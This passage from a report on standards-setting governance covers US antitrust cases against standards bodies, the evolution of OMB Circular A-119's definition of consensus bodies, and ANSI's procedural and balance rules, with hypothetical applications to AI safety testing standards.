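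The product was the sucker rod, a steel rod 25 to 30 feet long, used in strings to connect the pump jack at the top of an oil well to the pump at the bottom. Manufacturers traditionally forged each rod in one piece. Consolidated made its rods in three pieces and threaded the ends on, which cost less, and in 1981 it sold nearly 12 million feet of them. On 1 June of that year it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) for a licence to put the API monogram on the rods. API was a trade association and the only American body that set standards for oilfield equipment.

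API's specification had hardly changed since 1927, and J.M. Spanhel, the staff member in charge of licences, doubted that it covered a threaded design. He sent the matter to the sucker rod committee. The manufacturers' subcommittee left it to the users' subcommittee, which met on 24 June. According to its minutes, the users believed that Consolidated's rods did not meet the specification "because of tensile strength characteristics" and saw no reason to start work on a new specification. Consolidated took this as a complaint about the steel, which it could easily change. Spanhel took it as a decision to reject or postpone the application and refused the licence. When lawyers later questioned the subcommittee's members, none could recall a consensus.

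API appointed a group to revise the specification in September 1981, after Consolidated threatened to sue. It approved the new text in January 1983 and licensed the rods on 15 April. Consolidated sued seven days later over the time it had lost. It criticized the licensing procedure on many grounds, including that an applicant had no way to appeal against the committee or the staff.

Wisdom dismissed those criticisms in a footnote as irrelevant. Congress had not put API in charge of policing an industry, as it had done with the stock exchange in *Silver*, and the Supreme Court had said in 1985 that missing safeguards could not determine the antitrust analysis. The court assumed that the delay might have been unjustified and still upheld summary judgment for API.

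The court's main reason was that nobody had to follow API's advice. No law required the monogram, and Consolidated did not claim that API had pressed well owners to refuse its rods. The case therefore differed from *Radiant Burners*, where the utilities allegedly withheld gas from customers with unapproved burners, and from *Hydrolevel*, where the code had the force of law and the standard setter's officials had colluded with a competitor. Wisdom thought a valuable seal was no more a restraint of trade than a good review in *Consumer Reports*. He reasoned that if API judged products badly, buyers would try other rods, find that they worked and stop trusting the monogram. In the meantime, a manufacturer could offer warranties, free samples or independent tests.

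That reasoning suits a product that buyers can try cheaply, and Consolidated's customers had already tried miles of its product. It is weaker when failures are rare and disastrous, because buyers learn little from trying an uncertified product and may not dare to try one. Lawrence Sullivan, whose antitrust treatise Wisdom cited but declined to follow, would have condemned even a purely advisory standard if a plaintiff showed it to be unreasonable, because of the risk to competitors. Under Wisdom's approach, a plaintiff could still challenge an advisory standard under the rule of reason, but would have to prove harm to the market as a whole.

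Wisdom set aside the lack of an appeal and relied on other facts about procedure. The subcommittee that found fault with the rods consisted of buyers, who had no motive to drive a cheaper supplier out of business. API had followed its normal steps for a new product. It had approved another firm's three-piece rod, with welded ends, while Consolidated waited, which made a plot against innovation hard to believe. The specification stated its requirements in precise engineering terms. These facts did not prove that API was right about threaded rods, but they gave no evidence of an anticompetitive purpose, and Consolidated offered no other evidence of one.

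Wisdom shared White's concern about the effect of lawsuits. If every unjustified refusal could go to trial, he wrote, federal courts would become "boards of automatic review" for standards committees, and the fear of treble damages would discourage useful standards. He therefore required more evidence from plaintiffs, which keeps most disappointed applicants from reaching a jury but does not affect a case like Carlon's.

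### Four later suits

In the next disputes, courts mostly asked whether the plaintiff had evidence of an unlawful agreement or of harm to competition. The earliest, the First Circuit's *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), concerned pipe couplings. Clamp-All accused a trade association of pipe makers, and several of its members, of improper pricing and of acting improperly over the quality certification that states and private organisations provide. The defendants won. In an opinion by Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, the court accepted that competitors may have good reason to develop and promote a common specification, and it found too little evidence that the defendants' efforts to do so had unreasonably restrained trade.

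Eleven years later the same court considered a suit by DM Research, which sold purified water to medical laboratories. A standards body whose members included manufacturers and testing organisations had adopted guidelines that led laboratories to purify their own water on site, according to Casemine's *Insufficient Allegations for Antitrust Conspiracy*, a summary on a legal research site. The company said that the standards body had conspired with the College of American Pathologists. Boudin (1999), in *DM Research, etc. v. College of American*, took the company's factual allegations as true at that early stage. The suit still failed, because a guideline that hurts one supplier does not prove a conspiracy against it and the company alleged no facts that made one likely.

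The two remaining suits involved the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the main technical standards for mobile networks. In *Golden Bridge v. Motorola*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2008, a small technology company claimed that larger firms had agreed among themselves to remove its patented feature from a 3GPP standard, citing their emails and discussions before the vote. People who write a standard have to talk to one another, often outside formal meetings, and the court upheld judgment for the larger firms because such contacts were as consistent with ordinary standards work as with a conspiracy.

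The plaintiff in *TruePosition v. LM Ericsson* sold a method of finding a phone's location. It alleged that employees of Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent had used their positions as committee chairs, and departed from 3GPP's procedures, to keep the method out of the standard for fourth-generation networks. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania found its first complaint insufficient but allowed an amended one to proceed in 2012. The alleged breaches helped make it plausible that the three companies had an agreement. TruePosition did not have to prove its allegations at that stage.

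| Judge or court, and case | Alleged flaw in procedure | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom, *Consolidated Metal*, 1988 | Two-year delay; no route of appeal | API won without a trial | Buyers remained free to use unapproved rods; no evidence of conspiracy or harm to competition |
| Breyer, *Clamp-All*, 1988 | Improper behaviour over quality certification | Pipe makers won | Too little evidence that joint work on a specification unreasonably restrained trade |
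| Boudin, *DM Research*, 1999 | Unjustified guideline, allegedly the result of a conspiracy | Suit dismissed | No alleged facts that made a conspiracy likely |
| Fifth Circuit, *Golden Bridge*, 2008 | Private coordination before a vote | Larger firms won without a trial | Contacts consistent with ordinary standards work |
| Pennsylvania federal trial court, *TruePosition*, 2012 | Misuse of committee chairs; departures from the body's rules | Amended complaint allowed to proceed | Alleged breaches helped to make an agreement plausible |

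### How courts use procedure

In these cases, courts used procedure mainly as evidence of what the participants intended and whether they had agreed to it. The steel companies' payments to voters showed that they did not intend the decision to be made on the merits. API's use of its normal procedure was evidence of the opposite. Departures from a body's own rules can support an inference of conspiracy, as they did for TruePosition, because people acting independently have less reason to break the same rules for the same result. Contacts that the rules permit support that inference only weakly.

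*Allied Tube* also gives plaintiffs an answer to the usual defense in a standards case, that buyers benefit from the standard. A plaintiff can reply that a biased process gives no assurance of that benefit. Carlon could make this reply because it had also proved harm to competition. Consolidated had not proved such harm, so API never had to show that its procedure was sound.

The outcome of these suits depended on who had controlled the decision and how much power it carried in the market, rather than on whether an appeal was available. Allied was liable even though Carlon had what the jury called a full and effective appeal, and API won against Consolidated, which had no appeal. An appeal may still correct a bad decision before anyone sues.

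None of the six decisions required a standards body to be open or balanced as such. Openness contributed to the problem at the NFPA, where anyone could join and vote after 30 days, and the steel companies used that freedom to buy a majority. A limit on the share of votes that one interest could hold would have stopped them, and *Allied Tube* gives standards bodies a reason to adopt one but does not require it. API's case shows more clearly how balance can help in court. Unlike an association that lets only competitors vote, API could point to a committee of customers who had doubts about the rod even though they stood to gain from its lower price.

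## 1980 to 2016: the federal definition in OMB Circular A-119

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) drew up a list of procedures for every standards body to follow in Circular A-119, which no court in these disputes did. Its reason had little to do with antitrust. Federal agencies often use private groups' technical standards when they buy goods and write regulations, and OMB wanted agencies to use more of these standards and write fewer of their own.

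### Whom the Circular binds

A circular is an instruction to federal agencies that OMB expects to stay in effect for two years or more. A-119 applies to executive departments, government corporations and regulatory commissions, except independent commissions that have their own statutory rules on consensus standards. It does not apply to Congress, the courts or private groups.

The Circular affects private groups only through the government's choices as a buyer and regulator. When an agency writes a private standard into a regulation, firms that never joined the committee have to comply. A standards body that wants its standards to apply that widely has a reason to satisfy OMB's definition.

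### Conditions dropped, then restored as a definition

The edition of 17 January 1980 went further than the current one by setting procedural criteria that a private standards body had to meet before federal employees could take part in its work. It also required the Department of Commerce to set up a service for resolving procedural complaints against standards bodies. In 1981 the FTC, which was still considering its own rule on standard setting, decided to reopen its record for evidence of how the Circular had affected the practices of private standards bodies.

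OMB removed the criteria and the complaints service in 1982. The Department of Commerce (1983) reprinted the new edition in an order to its staff, with OMB's replies to more than 120 commenters. Some had argued that the criteria reduced the risk of antitrust abuse by opening the process to more people. OMB answered that mandatory criteria were "inappropriate, burdensome and costly" and peripheral to the Circular's aims. It conceded that the process was open to abuse and warned agencies that badly run standards work could suppress competition and exclude safer or cheaper products.

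The Justice Department's Antitrust Division did not oppose removing the criteria. Ronald Carr, its acting head, wrote to OMB on 22 June 1982 that the "due process" precondition was overly restrictive. He argued that agencies would often have to adopt a group's standards whether or not their staff had helped write them, so keeping staff out achieved little. Carr wanted federal representatives to join these groups and press for notice, an opportunity to comment, and requirements that state results instead of designs. He cited the Supreme Court's recent *Hydrolevel* decision on the boiler code as proof that standards could be misused against competitors, and thought open procedures would reduce that danger.

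Under the 1982 edition, agencies could treat an "industry standard" and a "consensus standard" alike because OMB counted both as voluntary standards. The 1993 edition kept the general policy that agencies should rely on voluntary standards whenever feasible.

Congress then gave the policy a statutory basis. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, passed in February 1996 despite its title, requires agencies to use technical standards "developed or adopted by voluntary consensus standards bodies". An agency may depart from this rule where compliance would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical, but its head must send OMB an explanation through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory. OMB (1996) read the legislative history as confirming that Congress meant the section to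 codify the Circular's policies. The statute was nevertheless narrower than the 1982 wording, because it favoured standards from consensus bodies rather than voluntary standards in general.

The statute did not define a consensus body, so the definition in the Circular became more important. OMB's *Circular No. A-119* (1998) listed five attributes: openness, balance of interest, due process, an appeals process and consensus. This edition restored procedural conditions but changed the penalty for failing them. Under the 1980 edition, federal employees could not attend the meetings of a group that failed the conditions. From 1998, they could attend, but the group's standards did not qualify for the preference in the statute.

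OMB defined only consensus, the last of the five attributes. Several commenters asked it to define openness, balance and due process as well, and OMB replied that the existing text was "sufficient at this time". Others wanted it to name ANSI as the means of identifying qualifying groups. OMB declined and left each agency to decide whether a group met the definition. An agency could therefore accept a group that ANSI had never accredited, and two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same group.

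OMB published fuller definitions in the 2016 edition, after collecting about 70 comments in 2012 and more than 80 on a draft in 2014. That edition appears to be still in force. OMB's *Circulars* page lists it as the latest, although the newest entries there date from December 2023. On OMB's *Memoranda 2026* page, none of the nine memoranda issued between 3 February and 24 June 2026 mentions A-119 in its title.

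### The definitions of 1998 and 2016

| Attribute | 1998 edition | 2016 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | The word alone | Interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination; procedures are transparent | Stricter |
| Balance | "Balance of interest", with no explanation | Meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties; no single interest dominates the decision | Stricter, but with no numerical limit |
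| Due process | The phrase alone | Public written procedures, adequate notice, time to review drafts and prepare objections, access to other participants' views, and a fair and impartial way to resolve conflicts | Stricter |
| Appeals process | The phrase alone | Impartial handling of procedural appeals | Stricter on impartiality; clearly limited to procedure |
| Consensus | General agreement, not necessarily unanimity; fair consideration of all comments; an attempt to resolve objections; reasons to each objector; a chance for members to change their votes | General agreement, not necessarily unanimity; consideration of comments and objections through fair, impartial, open and transparent processes | Looser |

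The change to consensus is the easiest to measure because the 1998 text set out specific steps. Suppose a heater maker objects that a draft standard excludes its motion sensor. Under the 1998 definition, the standards body had to tell the maker how it had handled the objection and why, and then let the voting members reconsider. The 2016 definition requires the body to consider the objection fairly but does not mention an individual reply or a second vote. The body could still give reasons to show that it had been fair, but if it gave none, the maker would find it harder to identify a step the body had missed.

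The other four attributes became stricter in that OMB specified duties where it had previously only named the attributes. But the new definitions can also protect a standards body from a more demanding reading. Before 2016, an agency might have taken "balance of interest" to mean equal numbers of producers and users. OMB explained that it wanted to allow flexibility in how bodies determine balance, and it set no quota of the kind found in ANSI's rules.

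A group of competitors could satisfy one of the two parts of the new text on balance without satisfying the other. If five AI developers each had one vote, they could argue that no company dominated. But they would have trouble showing meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, and an agency might reasonably treat all five as a single interest because they all sell the product that the standard governs.

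OMB also made clear in 2016 that a standard qualifies only if it has gone through a process with the five attributes. A document that a consensus body's staff wrote privately does not qualify, however respected the body is. But the definition covers standards that a consensus body has "developed or adopted", so a text written by a closed group can qualify later if a consensus body puts it through its own process. Much would then depend on whether that body's members were free to change the text. If a standard includes patented technology, the body must also have a policy under which patent owners license it on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty.

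### The consortia's objection

The 2014 draft alarmed people who worked with consortia, which write many computing and communications standards. The 1998 edition let agencies choose freely between consensus standards and other private ones. In the draft, OMB proposed that agencies prefer consensus standards to both government-written standards and other private ones. An agency that chose a consortium's non-consensus standard over a consensus standard would have had to report its reasons.

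Andrew Updegrove, a Boston lawyer, had represented more than 100 standards organisations, most of them consortia. In a comment to OMB, *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* (2014), he argued that all five attributes were to varying degrees problematic for such groups.

He argued that if OMB's openness requirement meant free or nearly free participation at every stage, companies would have little reason to pay consortium fees. Consortia usually give their standards away and charge companies a fee to help write them, whereas traditional standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies of their standards. As for the balance requirement, he feared that agencies would use ANSI's detailed criteria as a benchmark, and he doubted that consortia could interest non-technical people in joining a technical working group.

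The remaining objections were mostly about time. Updegrove asked whether a live debate would count as a fair way to resolve conflicting views, or whether a group would have to answer every objection in writing. An appeal could add weeks or months, and he believed few consortia had a formal appeals process. He found the definition of consensus vague because it did not specify the majority required, while the words "not necessarily unanimity" suggested one close to unanimity. Companies had started forming consortia in the early 1980s partly because traditional bodies were slow, and he did not expect the consortia's international members to rewrite their rules to suit a US government circular.

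Updegrove had a professional interest in the outcome, but the costs he described were real. His argument that the market keeps consortia fair is less convincing. In an earlier comment, from 2012, he had written that a consortium succeeds only if it attracts enough participants and if outsiders adopt its standards, which they are unlikely to do if they consider it unfair. That pressure is strong when customers can choose a rival standard, but much weaker when the consortium's members already control most of the market.

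His first choice was for OMB to delete the new preference "except in the case of health and safety standards", for which he accepted that ANSI's balance criteria might make good sense. AI safety falls on both sides of this distinction. The technology changes as quickly as anything the consortia work on, which supports his case for speed, but people outside the industry bear much of the risk, which is a reason to include them in the process.

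OMB kept all five attributes in the final text but softened some of the wording. It removed the phrase "at all stages" from the definition of openness after many commenters called it burdensome. It also changed "full access" to other participants' views to "access", explaining that it only wanted an adequate record for resolving objections and appeals. OMB did not prohibit participation fees, but it told agencies to consider whether fees and other barriers kept out small companies, public interest groups or the general public.

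OMB's draft definition of balance said that appropriate representation depended on the type of standard and the sector. Updegrove had welcomed this flexibility, but other commenters found the reference to sectors ambiguous or said that the main purpose of balance was to stop one interest from dominating. OMB agreed with them, deleted the reference and added wording about domination. It also expanded the draft's brief mention of an appeals process to require that appeals be handled impartially.

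The consortia gained more from changes to the rules that depend on the definition. OMB dropped the draft's explicit preference for consensus standards over other private standards, along with agencies' duty to report using a private non-consensus standard. Agencies must still report using a government-unique standard, one the government developed for its own use, in place of a consensus standard.

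OMB could not amend the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 when it revised the Circular in 2016. The Act guarantees qualifying standards bodies rule-of-reason treatment in antitrust cases. It takes the five attributes it requires from the Circular and cites the edition of 10 February 1998, so a body that wants its protection would be prudent to keep giving each objector reasons and letting members change their votes, as that edition requires. Updegrove complained in 2012 that Congress had probably excluded the vast majority of consortia from this protection, because their rules did not meet the Circular's specific requirements on appeals and consensus.

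### When a standard does not qualify

Section 5 of the 2016 edition still allows an agency to use a private standard that does not meet the definition if no suitable consensus standard exists, or if using the existing one would be inconsistent with law or impractical. The second exception is broad because "impractical" includes cases where a consensus standard would be less useful than another. Even when an agency has written a consensus standard into its requirements, OMB recommends that it consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative ways to comply.

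Agencies have slightly less freedom under the 2016 edition than they had in 1998, when OMB stated outright that it had no preference among private standards. The 2016 introduction says agencies may use whichever private standards best meet their needs, whether or not a consensus body wrote them. But the operative sections tie that freedom to cases where no consensus standard exists or the existing one is unsuitable. An agency that chose a closed group's standard over an equally good consensus standard would therefore find support in the introduction, but weaker support in the operative sections.

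Suppose a few frontier AI developers privately agree on a test of whether a model can help someone break into computer networks, and a federal agency wants its AI suppliers to pass it. If no consensus body has published a suitable test, the agency may write the developers' test into its contracts. It could also ask a consensus body to produce one, or write its own using the five attributes as a guide.

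Besides whether the test worked, the agency would have to consider other factors on OMB's list, including how far the group's process had the five attributes, whether smaller companies can comply, and what barriers kept others from taking part. Agencies should also take account of the antitrust laws. OMB expects them to give less scrutiny to largely empirical standards, such as methods of measurement, than to those that depend on less objective judgments. A method for counting successful break-ins would therefore deserve less scrutiny than a rule about how many successes make a model too dangerous to sell, especially if only the companies selling such models had agreed on the number.

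Federal use would make the test more valuable to its developers but also increase their legal exposure. The American Petroleum Institute won its case over sucker rods largely because buyers could ignore its monogram, whereas AI companies that wanted the agency's business could not ignore the test. A court might still have to separate the sales a rival lost through the government's decision from those it lost because private customers followed the developers' standard, since *Allied Tube* dealt with harm from private customers' choices. But the developers could not treat the agency's approval as a general defence. Carr had warned OMB in his 1982 letter, which the Department of Commerce reprinted, that government participation or approval does not shield private activity from the antitrust laws, and that companies might become careless if they thought it did.

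## The ANSI Essential Requirements in force

Under Circular A-119, each federal agency judges whether a standards body has the five attributes. ANSI makes a similar judgment about every standard that carries its label, using much more specific rules. The Essential Requirements set deadlines, specify how standards bodies should answer critics, and include a numerical benchmark for balance that is stricter for safety standards. They also allow standards bodies more flexibility in achieving balance than that benchmark implies.

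The current edition dates from January 2025. On 13 February 2026, ANSI (2026) told accredited bodies that this edition "remains in effect without change" and gave them until 9 March to confirm that they complied with all of it. ANSI's website still carried it in July 2026, and ANSI does not appear to have issued a later one.

Much of the practical detail comes from ANSI's training material, which has less authority than the rules. According to ANSI's *ANS Webinar Recordings* (2025), the Executive Standards Council, the committee in charge of the rules, does not have to follow the training. The council decides each question on the facts and may change its interpretation.

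### From project notice to approval

Suppose an accredited standards body decides to write the heater standard. It must follow ANSI's rules and its own written procedures, which the Executive Standards Council has already reviewed. NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) govern the accredited work of its information technology laboratory and make the latest ANSI text the "final controlling document" on procedure and policy.

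The body first sends ANSI a project notice, which ANSI publishes in its bulletin, *Standards Action*. The notice explains why the project is needed, identifies the groups it is likely to affect directly, and lists the interest categories expected on the consensus body, the people or organisations whose votes approve the standard. A company that makes heaters with motion sensors can therefore learn of the project before the committee settles on a mechanical switch. ANSI warns in its training slides that neither an announcement in the bulletin nor a message to the body's own members is enough. It expects the people running the project to know who has a stake in it and how to reach them.

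Someone may object that a project duplicates or conflicts with an American National Standard that already exists or that another body has announced. The standards body proposing the project must then try to arrange a discussion among representatives of the affected groups before it publishes a draft for comment. ANSI defines a conflict narrowly, as a case where following one standard would prevent a company from properly following the other. The participants discuss whether there is a compelling need for the new project, and they may agree to write separate standards. The outcome binds nobody unless the standards body agrees to be bound, so the owner of an older standard can argue against a competitor's project but cannot veto it.

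ANSI's requirements place few limits on drafting. A committee may start from an existing text, and the requirements apply to the consensus body, not to every working group that prepares text for it, unless the standards body's own procedures go further. Heater makers may therefore write the first draft among themselves. They lose exclusive control when the draft reaches the consensus body, whose other members can demand changes or vote against it. But by then the makers have chosen the structure and starting assumptions, and a user who wants a different approach has to persuade others to rework a finished draft.

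The draft next goes out for public comment. In July 2026, for example, the committee responsible for woodworking machinery opened its general safety standard to comment for 45 days, according to Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (2026). ANSI requires at least 45 days when readers can get an electronic copy within a day of asking. Anyone in a World Trade Organization member country can ask for a total of 60 days, although the trade rules allow exceptions for safety, health and the environment.

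The standards body must try to resolve every objection that relates to the proposal and must tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. An oral explanation is not enough. According to the slides, a committee also cannot ignore a comment because it seems poorly written, unimportant or philosophical, or because the objector has not suggested alternative wording. If the heater committee rejects the newcomer's test data, it must give the newcomer written reasons, which a court could later read.

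The committee must then send its voting members all unresolved objections, its attempts to resolve them, and any substantive changes to the text. Every member may respond, confirm an earlier vote or change it. This step, which standards bodies call recirculation, matters because ANSI allows a body to hold the final ballot during the public comment period, so members may have voted before they saw an outsider's evidence. A substantive change, such as changing a single "shall" to "should", also needs a new round of public comment, which the body may limit to the altered passage.

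ANSI still requires accredited bodies to give each objector reasons for how they handled the objection, and to let voters change their votes. OMB dropped both requirements from its definition of consensus in 2016. Meeting them should help an accredited body that wants the protection of the 2004 antitrust statute.

Outsiders have a slightly weaker position than voting members. When a standards body answers a public comment, it may set a date by which the commenter must ask to remain on record as unsatisfied. If the commenter does not reply, the body may treat the objection as resolved, and the commenter loses the right to a procedural appeal. A small company that does not monitor its mail could lose this right by missing one letter. The body may never do this to a voting member, because a member's "no" vote stands until the member changes it.

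An objector who remains dissatisfied appeals first to the standards body. The body must have an impartial and readily available way to hear complaints about anything it did or failed to do. It must decide promptly and in writing. Any fee must be fixed and reasonable, and the appellant must be able to request a waiver. The appellant must prove that the body's action or inaction has harmed or will harm the appellant.

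ANSI requires standards bodies to hear appeals about procedure but lets them choose whether to hear technical appeals. The heater newcomer could complain that the committee never examined its test results, but it could not insist that the appeals panel decide whether a motion sensor is safer than a mechanical switch. If the newcomer wins, the committee may have to examine the results properly and could still reach the same conclusion.

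Once its own appeals are over, the standards body sends ANSI's Board of Standards Review its evidence, including the votes, the unresolved objections and any efforts to recruit missing interests. A party harmed by the process can challenge the board's approval, with a final appeal to a separate ANSI Appeals Board. ANSI members sit on these boards, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. ANSI has authorised some experienced bodies, called audited designators, to approve their own standards without prior review by the Board of Standards Review. Complaints about them go to the Executive Standards Council.

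| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Comments on the project notice | 30 days from publication |
| Reply to a written request for information or discussion | Within 30 days after that comment period |
| Discussion of an alleged conflict or duplication | Within 90 days after the same comment period; the body is excused if it tried in good faith to arrange one |
| Written report of the discussion | Within 30 days after it ends |
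| Public comment on a draft | At least 30 days for a short revision printed in full in the bulletin; 45 days if an electronic copy is available within a day; otherwise 60 days |
| Final ballot | Set by the standards body |
| Appeal against an action | A reasonable limit, set in the applicable procedures |
| Appeal against a failure to act | No limit |

ANSI sets no deadline for the whole process, and a body that keeps making substantive changes must submit each round of them for public review. At any time after approval, a directly interested party harmed by a standard can ask ANSI to withdraw its approval for cause. ANSI also audits accredited bodies regularly. These checks could help a company founded after the committee voted, though by then its competitors may have sold compliant products for years.

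### Open participation and attempted balance

Standards writers use "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation, and ANSI uses "shall" for openness and "should" for balance. Participation "shall be open" to everyone with a direct and material interest. A standards body cannot require people to join an organisation before they vote, and ANSI's slides say it cannot refuse applications from an entire type of person or entity. A rule that only heater manufacturers may apply would therefore violate the openness requirement, even if the manufacturers promised to publish every draft and answer every comment.

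This duty is qualified because the rules prohibit only "undue" financial barriers and "unreasonable" technical restrictions, so some fees and some tests of expertise are permissible. ANSI does not approve fees in advance, but a standards body should be ready to defend its charges if someone appeals. The standards body may also limit the size of its consensus body and keep a waiting list. A consumer group entitled to apply could therefore find that it cannot afford the fee or that all the seats are taken.

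The Essential Requirements recommend balance but do not mandate it: the process "should have a balance of interests". The body must, however, seek balance by looking for participants from different interest categories, and it must actively seek and fully consider the views of users. If its membership does not meet ANSI's numerical benchmark, and ANSI has not approved a different formula for that body, it must carry out further outreach.

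ANSI proposed this outreach clause to clarify what standards bodies had to do about the membership of a consensus body. The council also confirmed that a standards body must keep evidence of its efforts for auditors and make it available to the Board of Standards Review. The amendment made recruitment efforts easier for reviewers to check and enforce, but it left "should" in the sentence about balance, so standards bodies were not obliged to find volunteers who might not exist.

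The evidence must show that the body tried to recruit from the missing group. If the heater committee has plenty of manufacturers but no consumers, the body must seek out consumers specifically, perhaps by writing to consumer organisations or publishing a notice that names the empty category. A general invitation to join is not enough. The slides present pausing work during recruitment as good practice, not as a requirement. An unbalanced committee can therefore obtain approval if it has searched hard and kept its records, unless its own accredited procedures require more.

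Some consumer seats are empty because taking part costs money. In May 2022 ANSI and five founding contributors, including the testing organisations Underwriters Laboratories and NSF International, started a fund to support consumer participation, with priority for health and safety work. Some standards bodies also pay consumers' expenses, but ANSI does not require them to.

ANSI's 2022 amendments dealt with a different weakness, the difficulty of knowing whom a participant represents. A standards body must now disclose funding that a voting member receives from the body or others, so that it can decide whether the money affects the member's interest category. If a heater company pays for a retired engineer's travel, the engineer should therefore normally count as a producer, not as an independent expert. Interested parties can ask for a list of the members with their affiliations and categories,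 and for the sponsors of anyone who serves as an individual. The project notice must now also name the expected categories.

These measures make a misleading headcount easier to detect, but a committee can be dominated even when the headcount is accurate. ANSI defines dominance as authority, leadership or influence that comes from superior leverage, strength or representation and excludes fair consideration of other views. Its slides list the belief that a balanced committee cannot be dominated as a common mistake. Two heater companies might hold few seats and still write the agenda, schedule meetings when others cannot attend, and control when ballots go out.

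A standards body has no duty to test for dominance unless a directly and materially interested party complains of it in writing. The body must then investigate promptly instead of leaving the complaint for a later appeal, and anyone with a conflict of interest should step aside. ANSI prescribes no specific test, but its guidance suggests looking for conduct such as controlling the schedule or preventing others from expressing their views.

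Requiring a complaint before any inquiry into dominance spares uncontroversial projects, but it relies on the people with the least influence to complain. They may not know who chose the agenda, or may depend on the dominant company for business. The body accused of allowing the dominance is also the first to judge the complaint. ANSI can review the matter later, and the written record may help, but by then the complainant may already have lost the important votes.

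### The one-third benchmark

Under ANSI's benchmark for balance, no interest category should have more than one-third of the seats on the consensus body for a safety-related standard, or a majority of the seats for any other standard. The rules introduce both figures with the word "historically" and let a standards body ask the Executive Standards Council to approve an alternative, so a departure from the benchmark does not automatically stop a standard.

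The rules do not define "safety-related". According to the slides, ANSI assumes that a standard is safety-related if "safety" appears in its title or scope. A body that writes safety standards must address the balance requirements for them in its accredited procedures. A standard for preventing heater fires would almost certainly count as safety-related, but the classification would be less clear for a reliability standard covering a product whose failures occasionally injure people.

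The benchmark's effect depends on the voting rule. ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement among directly and materially interested parties, which means more than a simple majority, and treats a vote as only part of the evidence for it. In ANSI's example of a suitable rule, a majority of the consensus body must vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, must approve. A standards body may propose another method.

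A hypothetical heater committee has 24 members, with eight producers, eight users and eight general-interest members. Each category has exactly one-third of the seats, so the committee satisfies the safety benchmark. The table shows how the sample rule would apply to four ballots, assuming that everyone who votes against the standard gives relevant reasons.

| Ballot | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
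|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Only the producers object | 16 | 8 | 0 | Passes: 16 of 24 is exactly two-thirds |
| The producers object and one other member abstains | 15 | 8 | 1 | Fails: 15 of 23 is about 65 per cent |
| Only the producers approve | 8 | 16 | 0 | Fails: 8 of 24 is one-third |
| Only 13 members respond; the producers approve, four others object and one abstains | 8 | 4 | 1 | Passes: 8 of 12 is two-thirds |

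If all 24 members vote yes or no, the producers cannot pass a standard alone, because they need eight votes from other categories. They also cannot block one if the other 16 members approve it. But if one user or general-interest member abstains, the producers can block the standard, because it then has 15 votes and needs 16. A united category at the one-third benchmark therefore needs only one abstention from another category to block a standard.

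The last ballot shows why turnout matters as much as the allocation of seats. With 11 members silent, the producers cast every vote in favour and overcome four objections. Abstentions can have an even larger effect, because they count towards turnout but not towards the two-thirds needed for approval. Eight producers could approve a standard unanimously if the other 16 members all abstained. The sample arithmetic would allow that result, but a reviewer would have good reason to doubt that the parties had reached substantial agreement.

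Several ANSI rules make such outcomes less likely. Every member of the consensus body must have an opportunity to vote, including those who miss a meeting. A standards body cannot announce that it will count silence as approval or treat an unanswered "no" as withdrawn. These rules would also have made it harder to win by packing a single meeting, as the steel companies did in *Allied Tube*, because absent members could still have voted.

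A member who wants to block a standard also has to explain why. If the ballot clearly warns members, the body may exclude from the two-thirds calculation any negative vote submitted without comments or with comments unrelated to the proposal. If all eight producers vote "no" without giving reasons, the heater standard would normally pass by 16 votes to none. If they do give reasons, the committee must try to answer them and then circulate any unresolved objections. The member who abstained can read the exchange and cast the sixteenth vote. The producers may still block the standard, but they have to put their technical objections in writing, and their rivals can respond.

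Producers would have far more power if the standard were not safety-related, because they could then hold 12 of the 24 seats, just short of a majority. At full turnout, they would need only four votes from other categories to pass a standard. They could block one on their own, even if three of the 12 voted for it, because nine objections would leave only 15 votes in favour. The looser limit on seats prevents producers from approving a standard without outside support, but it does little to stop them from rejecting a new technology.

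These calculations depend on the categories describing real differences of interest. The standards body must consider at least the producer, user and general interest categories, though it may choose others if they suit the subject. ANSI suggests consumers, insurers, retailers, workers, regulators and testing laboratories, among others. It requires each category to have a distinct definition and reserves "general interest" for people who do not fit another defined category.

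The rules also forbid a body from creating interest categories "for the purpose of avoiding balance requirements". Suppose the heater body put makers of fan heaters in one category and makers of ceramic heaters in another, with eight seats each. Neither category would exceed one-third of the seats, yet producers would hold 16 of the 24 and could pass a standard over everyone else's objections. The division would look like an evasion because both groups sell products that the standard would govern. Separate categories for manufacturers and retailers would be harder to object to, even though a retailer that earns most of its income from one manufacturer may vote with it. Because the prohibition concerns the body's purpose, an objector would have to show why the body drew the categories that way as well as how they affected the vote.

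### Patents, testing bodies and urgent standards

Most of the Essential Requirements concern how participants reach a decision, but a few, such as the patent rules, limit what they can put in the standard. ANSI encourages participants to disclose essential patents, meaning those a company would have to use to comply with the standard. Once notified of such a patent, the standards body must obtain a written assurance from the holder. The holder can state that it has no essential patent claim, or promise to license the claim, for instance on reasonable terms free of unfair discrimination. Without this rule, a heater maker could persuade the committee to require its patented switch and then refuse to let competitors use it.

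ANSI also bars a standard from naming a particular testing or certifying body. A heater standard may describe how to tip the heater, how to measure the delay and what result counts as a pass, but it may not require manufacturers to use a named laboratory. The ban protects competition among laboratories. It also protects manufacturers from a laboratory that has ties to their rivals and could charge them more or test their products last. It does not stop a retailer from insisting on a particular laboratory's mark, because ANSI's rules don't govern retailers' purchasing decisions. Nor does it stop a standards body from writing a test that only one laboratory has the equipment to perform. An excluded laboratory would then have to challenge the technical requirement itself.

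The antitrust policy is a single sentence requiring accredited bodies to develop American National Standards, and to conduct meetings among competitors, in accordance with applicable antitrust and competition laws. It contains no list of forbidden subjects and no test for telling a safety requirement from an unlawful exclusion. A committee has to consult the law itself to find out, for example, whether heater makers may discuss their production plans.

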